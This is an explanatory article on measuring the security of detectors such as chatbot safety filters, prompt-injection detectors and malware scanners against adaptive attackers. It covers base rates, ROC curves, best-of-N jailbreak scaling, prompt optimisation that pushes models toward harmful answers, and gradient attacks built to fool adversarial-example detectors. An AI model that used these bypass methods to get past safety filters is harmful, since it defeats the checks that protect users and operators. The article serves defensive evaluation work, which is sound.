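# Reporting the Security of Detectors Against Attackers Who Adapt

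## What a detector does and what its detection rate measures

A detector is a program that scores an input or an output and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Email services use detectors to catch malware, universities use them to catch machine-written essays, and the companies behind large language models (the systems that power chatbots such as Claude and Gemini) use them to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Makers usually advertise a detector by its detection rate, the share of bad items it caught in a test. This rate often falls once an attacker can adjust inputs to the detector. Even when nobody is attacking, it is an incomplete measure because it leaves out how often the detector flags harmless items.

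### From score to decision

Consider a filter that screens the prompts people send to a chatbot. A classifier, usually a neural network trained for the job, turns each prompt into a number, and a higher number means a closer resemblance to the harmful examples in its training data. The operator picks a threshold. Prompts that score above it trigger a refusal, a warning or a closer check, and the rest go through. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe filters that Google DeepMind built against cyber misuse, and their rule fits on one line:

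flag x if σ(f(x) + b) > τ

Here f(x) is the classifier's raw score for the prompt x, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training determines f and b. The threshold τ is set afterwards, and the operator can change it without retraining.

Some detectors have no adjustable threshold. Kramár and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models simply instructed to classify prompts, which return a verdict without a score. Other detectors produce many scores for one input. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents one that gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

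### Kinds of detector

Chat models commonly have an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. Both exist largely because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that a jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both filters and the answer still serves the harmful goal. Some answers look harmless without the prompt, so Anthropic moved to a classifier that judges the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

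A detector can use less compute by working from the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes each token, and a classifier that uses them is called a probe. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds little computation. Alfano and colleagues built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the language model it monitors.

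Prompt-injection detectors face a different attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in data that a model processes, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. The victim is usually the user, and the instruction may be one that a safety filter would not flag, such as "forward this file." In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) criticize some existing detectors for failing to distinguish the two attacks, which can add false alarms.

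Malware scanners are older than all of these. Many compare a file with signatures, which are stored patterns of known malicious code or behaviour. Model-file scanners apply similar checks to files used to share trained models, since some formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Although a signature either matches or doesn't, Axelsson (2000) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that its designer still faces a trade-off, because a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also matches more innocent activity.

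Detectors of AI-written text, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. They are meant to flag machine-written text, as other detectors are meant to flag harmful prompts. A false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating.

### Two rates, one threshold

To test a detector one needs a set of harmful items and a set of harmless ones, with labels that somebody trusts. Two fractions follow:

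detection rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items

false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

The detection rate is also called the true positive rate or recall. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, and at least one released detector appeared to do this in a test. Xin and colleagues assembled 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, flagged all of the harmful prompts and all of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard, also from Meta, flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, so it ranks below PromptGuard if detection rate is the only measure.

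A threshold, together with the two rates it produces, is an operating point. Jacob and colleagues ran PromptGuard on their own benchmark, counting only its verdicts of "prompt injection", and moved the threshold:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

All three rows describe the same detector, so a reader who learns only that it "catches 22.8%" doesn't know its false positive rate at that setting. An operating point also doesn't necessarily carry over to other data. Meta's own evaluation, for example, had put PromptGuard at 71% detection with 1% false positives.

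Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. Coin-flipping traces the diagonal between the two corners, so a useful detector has to stay above it. The area under the curve, AUROC, condenses the whole plot into one number. If D(u) is the detection rate at false positive rate u, then

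AUROC = ∫ D(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC is popular partly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this means it includes thresholds an operator would never use. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1% will use only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates up to 1% and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.99 but is useless to that operator.

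Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low false positive rate. The smallest model that Jacob and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 7.6% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. Of two of their mid-sized models, the one with the higher AUROC (0.976 against 0.971) caught fewer injections at that same rate (43% against 71%). Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found the same reversal within a single detector. Giving it the user's request as context raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its detection rate at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%.

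Alfano and colleagues report such a case with their own product. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, their probe had the highest AUROC of six methods, 0.962, but all three language-model classifiers beat it on the part of the ROC curve below 10% false positives. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between whether a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts and whether it makes acceptable decisions to block or allow. AUROC measures the ranking, while the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate measures the decisions, which are what a deployed filter has to get right.

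### The base-rate problem

How low the false positive rate has to be depends on how rare harmful inputs are. Suppose a chat service receives one million prompts, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

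Of 10,094 flags, 95 are right. That is 0.94%, so a person whose prompt the filter has just blocked is almost certainly innocent. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are harmful (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem, on which Axelsson based an argument about intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for break-ins. He begins with a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test is 99% accurate on both sick and healthy people, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who guess far higher are ignoring how rare the disease is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

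Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that the person on duty would have stopped checking them. He concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks.

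The same is true of the chat filter. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct at 95% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. If 1 in 100 were harmful, about half of the same filter's flags would be correct. In a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99% would be. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore almost useless for estimating precision in service when it is measured on a balanced benchmark. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when harmful prompts are rare. The filter is 99.0% accurate on its million prompts, while a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

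### Which harmless inputs, and how many

A false positive rate depends on which harmless inputs are tested. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. Alfano and colleagues, using thresholds fixed in advance, flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and 5.7% of harmless security requests. Xin and colleagues deliberately used harmless prompts that were close to harmful ones, so LlamaGuard's 6% false positive rate probably overstates how often it would wrongly flag the average user's prompts, though it may be about right for a security professional.

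The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool output or per task. Liu examined detectors that screen everything an AI agent's tools return, where one false alarm can stop the whole task. A detector that flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs would have stopped 69% of tasks. The same detector had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a test on web pages would not have revealed the problem.

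Very low rates also take a lot of data to establish. With 417 harmless prompts, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.24%. Alfano and colleagues note that even zero flags in 3,217 sessions leaves a true rate of up to 0.12% plausible. Researchers who study AI-written text have an advantage because they can use writing that predates the technology. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The rates were very low for the label "AI", but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, and Pangram flagged 2.

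### How strictly an operator can set a filter

Operators therefore fix the false positive rate first and accept whatever detection rate results. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) calls a near-zero false positive rate essential for text detectors, since a false accusation does far more damage than a missed machine-written essay. Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic (50), followed by missed attacks (5) and false alarms on harmless security questions (2).

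Anthropic's first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues say that this rate, along with the computing power the system required, limited how far the company could deploy it. The system's successor flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 of every million conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags, or one in five, could be correct.

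A cascade can loosen the constraint. A first detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a better one and refuses nobody itself. In an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, a rate that would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal. The final decision still has to meet the low target.

The PromptShield results show what meeting it can cost. Jacob and colleagues measured their best detector at four false positive rates. The last two columns apply those rates to the million prompts of the earlier example, with 100 attacks among them:

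| False positive rate | Detection rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 500 | 8.7% |

These detection rates are slightly inflated because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, which they say they regret. At the strictest setting, the detector misses more than half of the attacks, and most of those attacks came from published templates that nobody had adapted to evade it.

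## Why a rate on fixed test inputs does not measure security

A detection rate measured on published templates, as in the PromptShield test, mostly reflects how well a detector catches attackers who copy those templates. A tester needs a different measurement to learn how well it catches attackers who study the detector and adapt.

### Average case, worst case and budget

Let T be a fixed collection of harmful test inputs. Let g be something an attacker wants, such as a phishing email that reaches its target, and let G(g) be the set of all inputs that would achieve g if the detector let them through. Three quantities then describe how well the detector resists attack:

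average detection rate = P(detector flags x), with x drawn from T

worst-case detection rate = the smallest P(detector flags x) for any x in G(g)

success within budget q = P(at least one of x₁, …, x_q is in G(g) and passes)

In the last formula, the attacker submits inputs one at a time and may choose each one after seeing the detector's responses to the earlier ones. Averaging the formula over a list of goals gives the attack success rate at a budget of q queries. This rate depends on the attacker as well as the detector.

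A detector that flags 990 of the 1,000 possible wordings of one harmful request has an average detection rate of 99%, but its worst-case rate is zero because the other ten wordings always pass. With a single query, an attacker who picks a wording at random has a 1% chance of success, while one who already knows one of the ten always succeeds.

Nobody can compute the worst case for a chatbot. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast chatbots with image classifiers, where researchers usually agreed on a limit (such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range) and had algorithms that searched well within it. Researchers studying language models almost always let the attacker submit any text, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful, so G(g) has no clear boundary. Automated search is also weaker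 on text, and Rando and colleagues note that people working by hand still found worse failures than the algorithms did. A tester can realistically estimate only success within a budget, and only for the kinds of attack they tried.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on static tests has four premises:

1. A static test uses inputs that somebody chose without regard to the detector under test.
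2. An attacker chooses inputs after seeing the detector's responses.
3. Some inputs pass the detector and still do harm.
4. An attacker can find such inputs at a bearable cost.

If all four hold, the static detection rate puts no upper limit on the attacker's success. Catching 99% of a test set is not evidence that a detector will withstand every attacker it faces, although the detector may do so.

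Static tests, by definition, use inputs that aren't tuned to the detector being tested. Some are harder than others, since a benchmark may include old jailbreaks tuned against a different model, which are harder than plain requests. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) say in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* that such fixed collections implicitly assume an adversary who doesn't adapt.

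Whether attackers see a detector's responses depends on the product. A chatbot user learns of a refusal at once. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite case, Facebook's four-layer spam detector. Its outer layers block high-volume probing, and the verdict does not come back instantly. They call some systems "invisible" because an attacker may get no usable feedback and may not know that machine learning was involved. The assumption that attackers see the responses is therefore more plausible for a chat filter than for a system like that.

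A static test usually shows that harmful inputs can pass the detector. If the detection rate is below 100%, the detector missed at least one test input labelled harmful. That input is a bypass unless the label was wrong or the model behind the detector refused anyway. A rate of 100% doesn't show whether harmful inputs outside the test set can pass.

Most of the disagreement is over how much effort a successful attack takes. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines attacks on image classifiers sold as cloud services. Research papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services, and common mistakes had inflated the published figures. By contrast, people who adapt their attacks to language-model filters have often found bypasses with little effort. General arguments can't settle whether a particular detector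 is easy to beat, so somebody has to attack it and record the effort required.

### What repetition does to a 1% miss rate

Even an attacker who learns nothing from the responses gains from trying again. If one try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of evading the filter, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

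This holds only if every request has the same 1% chance. An average of 1% can also come from a tenth of requests that pass 10% of the time and nine-tenths that never pass, or from one request in a hundred that always passes. A static test with one try per request can't distinguish these cases, yet they diverge quickly:

| Tries per request | Every request passes 1% of the time | A tenth pass 10% of the time, the rest never | One in a hundred always passes |
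|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A report should give results for each request, not just the average. Suppose a tester makes 100 tries at each of 200 requests and gets 200 successes in all. If the successes are spread evenly, about one per request, an attacker who keeps trying will get past the detector on almost any request. If 20 requests account for all of them, the other 180 may be safe from this kind of attack, and the developer knows which 20 to work on. The subject of those requests also matters. A detector that fails only on requests for mild insults is safer than one that fails only on requests for nerve agents, though both could have a 1% miss rate.

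The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Many detectors are deterministic: they always give the same input the same score, so submitting one blocked text a hundred times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) says that repeated jailbreak attempts in general have to differ, either because the attacker varies the input or because the model or defence behaves randomly. It recommends counting the distinct responses they produce as a check.

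### Searching with feedback

An attacker who learns from the detector's responses can need far fewer tries than one who guesses at random. Suppose an input has ten features with four possible settings each, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations passes the detector. An attacker who guesses at random without repeating a guess needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the detector also returns a score that drops whenever one more feature has the right setting, the attacker can fix the features one by one, trying at most three alternatives for each, and will pass within 31 tries. The detector catches the same combinations in both cases, so its average detection rate is the same.

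Real detectors seldom return only a pass-or-block verdict. With only that verdict, this attacker would have to go back to guessing, though it could still reveal which of two changes helped.

Shamsi and colleagues tried guided search on four chat models. They took software designed to improve prompts for ordinary tasks and had it revise the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to raise a "danger score". Another model assigned this score, between 0 and 1, to each answer. The mean score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 0.046 to 0.347 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.645 to 0.774.

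These figures show that a static result can be far too optimistic, but not how much of the difference came from feedback, because the experimenters compared the results with those of the original prompt rather than with those of an equal number of blind variations. The attacker also controlled the system prompt, which a developer can do but an ordinary chat user can't. The model that graded the final answers had also guided the search, so some of the rise may come from answers fitted to that model's scoring. The experimenters checked 25 of its scores by hand and agreed with them.

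### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made blind repetition a standard test. They submitted each of 159 harmful requests with random surface changes until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 varied tries per request, and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, 100 tries per request succeeded on half the requests and cost $9 in total. At 500 tries, varying the requests raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of resubmitting them unchanged.

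These experiments, like most in this literature, measured a model's own refusals rather than a separate detector's performance. The same arithmetic applies to a detector, but the percentages can't be used as estimates for one.

Hughes and colleagues also noticed a regularity. If ASR is the share of requests that succeed within N tries, then

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of input. This is a power law, and it let them predict the success rate at 10,000 text tries from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

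If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than the power law seen in the average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests follow this exponential and traced the slower average to differences between requests. After k tries, the requests that haven't yet succeeded are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law. The few requests with very low p therefore determine how fast the average failure rate falls. Llama 3 8B, an open model, didn't follow the power law because it had no such requests, and all 159 succeeded within the budget.

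It follows that a tester can forecast success at a large budget by estimating how p varies across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Their forecast for N tries from a test with n tries is

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

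where α comes from the fit. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts of this kind from 100 tries missed the true rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, which plugs each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, missed by 12.0 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible, when many such requests fall on the 300th or the 800th.

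The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a specially trained model succeeded more often than random surface changes on the first try. The random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of attack success rates. Comparing one product's rate after one try with another's after 1,000 tries would be such a comparison.

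Models can change places too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models with no jailbreak at all. They first took each model's single most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to the same unchanged request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
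|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a test with one try per request, Phi-4 would score slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B. After 10,000 tries, the gap between them is 47 percentage points. Repeated tries alone don't always work, since 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B never produced a harmful answer.

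The right-hand column may be somewhat too high because an automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and its mistakes, like the model's, accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, then checking 10,000 answers per request would produce at least one false success for 63% of the requests that had no real one. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent jailbreak by hand for this reason.

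Researchers still disagree about the exact curve. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no clean power law and that the exponent gradually increases with the number of tries. His model, fitted on up to 100 variations of each request, predicted results at 10,000. If he is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent will understate success over very many tries. This fits a remark by Hughes and colleagues that their forecasts ran low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models of modest size, mostly attacked by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside customer can't do. He also excludes attacks that refine a prompt from one try to the next. All these curves describe repeated tries without feedback, and success may rise much faster for an attacker who learns from each try.

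### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A related line of work asks what will happen across a whole deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, give each query x an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For n queries they define

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x₁), …, p(x_n)

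aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

The overall chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query looks safe. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

To forecast the worst query, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest test scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points tend to lie on a straight line, which the researchers extend to deployment scale. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method can therefore forecast a failure even when no test query has produced one. It assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the adversary doesn't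 adapt.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred, and the test scores may show no sign of them. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the straight-line forecast of how likely a model was to open its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models they tried. An attacker who searches for failures produces exactly such rare inputs, so a forecast based on fixed test data can be badly wrong about that attacker even if it predicts ordinary use well.

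Even the probability for one request is unstable. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could shift it by several orders of magnitude.

### Do real attackers adapt?

Apruzzese and colleagues object that researchers have been defending against gradient-based attacks, which rarely occur in practice. A gradient measures how a model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and many published attacks depend on it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They closely studied a small subset of the others and found that the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based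 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network-intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query, and describes simple changes made blindly as the more practical threat.

This is a good reason not to judge every detector by the strongest attack in the literature. As Apruzzese and colleagues say, a defence that stops only unskilled attackers is still useful if most attackers are unskilled. But the evidence is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. Successful evasion leaves little trace in an incident database, and they write "we cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

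Attackers also don't need gradients to adapt. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For the purposes of a security report, these teams were adaptive attackers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best result. Adapting may also be starting to require less skill, since Shamsi and colleagues used off-the-shelf software. Even people who only copy attacks are using ones that somebody else found by searching, so once a new bypass is public, a test set that predates it no longer represents them either.

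Static tests are worth keeping because anyone can repeat them with little effort. A developer can run one overnight on every new version of a filter, while a serious adaptive attack often needs skilled people and produces results that are hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update hosted models without notice, so a second team may not be attacking the same system. But static tests don't estimate security against attackers who adapt, because they don't sample the attacks those attackers would use.

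### What a static rate does measure

A static detection rate estimates the share of attacks a detector will catch when they resemble those in the test set. A spam filter facing mass mailings from a known kit may need to catch little else. The rate also shows whether a new version of the detector is worse at catching known attacks.

A poor result on fixed test inputs is strong evidence that a detector is weak against adaptive attackers, because anyone can submit those inputs. If a fifth of them pass and do harm, a capable attacker will succeed at least a fifth of the time on the first try. A good result is only weak evidence that the detector can resist adaptive attackers.

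This problem affects false positive rates least. Ordinary users don't search for harmless prompts that trigger a filter, so a large fixed sample of real traffic gives a sound estimate of how often the filter will wrongly flag their prompts, as long as their habits stay roughly the same.

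## What makes an attack adaptive: lessons from image classifiers

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the detector under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it more strictly. The attacker starts once the defence is complete, uses everything they know about it, and is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can observe, and what resources they have. If the defender then changes the detector, somebody has to design a new attack. Rerunning an old attack on a filter that has been patched against it is a static test.

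Much of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "frog". The limits on the attacker are clearer for these programs than for chatbots.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For an image x with the correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

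distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. With ε = 8/255 of the pixel range, people usually see no difference between the two pictures. Most of the experiments below use MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

The standard search method follows the gradient. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model gets closer to a mistake, and repeats one step:

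x_next = project(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, and "project" pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε. This method, projected gradient descent, typically runs for a hundred steps or more. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step version, is much weaker, but many early defenders tested against little besides this version.

### Attacks that are strong but not adaptive

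AutoAttack, the usual generic attack on image classifiers, runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of the benchmark RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its variety of attacks and its automatic check that each has run long enough. But AutoAttack isn't tailored to the defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) compared it with their own hand-built attacks on four defences. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-built attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many systems that flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them.

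In a transferred attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against one model and submits them to another. This often works because different models make similar mistakes. But Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim that a defence keeps 40% accuracy. The attack becomes adaptive if the attacker builds the first model as a copy of the defended one.

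A large static set of attacks isn't adaptive either, and neither is an attack designed for an earlier defence and reused unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues found that such reuse was common in papers that reported "adaptive" tests.

### What the attacker knows and sees

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning, recommending that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker can't see inside the running system.

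What the attacker can see is a separate matter, the access level:

| Access level | What the attacker sees | How the attacker can search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights | Compute the gradient directly |
| Score-based | The score for each submitted input | Make small changes, compare the scores and so estimate the gradient |
| Decision-only | Only the final verdict | Start from an input that passes and move along the boundary between verdicts towards the desired input |

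An attacker with less access to the model mostly just needs more queries. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks without access to the model's internals may need over 100,000 queries. Given enough queries, an attack that sees only the model's decisions can often find changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks.

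A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers with less access, since a white-box attacker can do everything those attackers can. A defence that withstands attackers with less access may still fail against a white-box attacker. A successful white-box attack doesn't show how much effort an outside customer would need to break the defence.

### Ten detectors and a better loss function

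Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. All ten were meant to flag adversarial images. The two researchers attacked them in three roles:

- a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know that there is a detector;
- a perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector and all its parameters;
- a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the design and training method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

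Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a wrong label t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for label i. The loss ℓ falls as label t's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once label t leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between changing the image little and fooling the classifier.

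To attack a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more label. If the classifier has N labels and the detector's raw score D(x) is positive when it flags an image, the combined system is

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra label scores 15, so G marks the image as adversarial. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra label scores 5, so G keeps the classifier's label. An attacker who runs the basic attack on G instead of Z and aims for an ordinary label therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The formula also keeps all the scores at a similar size, which helps because gradient search works badly when one part of the loss is thousands of times larger than another.

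The table shows four of the detectors. "Change" is the average distance between the original and altered images.

| Detector | Images | Detection rate, zero-knowledge attacker | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
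| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Check for unstable answers when parts of the network are randomly switched off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The perfect-knowledge attacks on the two detectors in the top rows succeeded every time, but they had no limit on the size of the change, and such attacks should always succeed eventually. The size of the change is therefore more informative than the success rate. Both detectors caught at least 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them, but they forced an attacker with full knowledge of them to change the image only about a tenth more.

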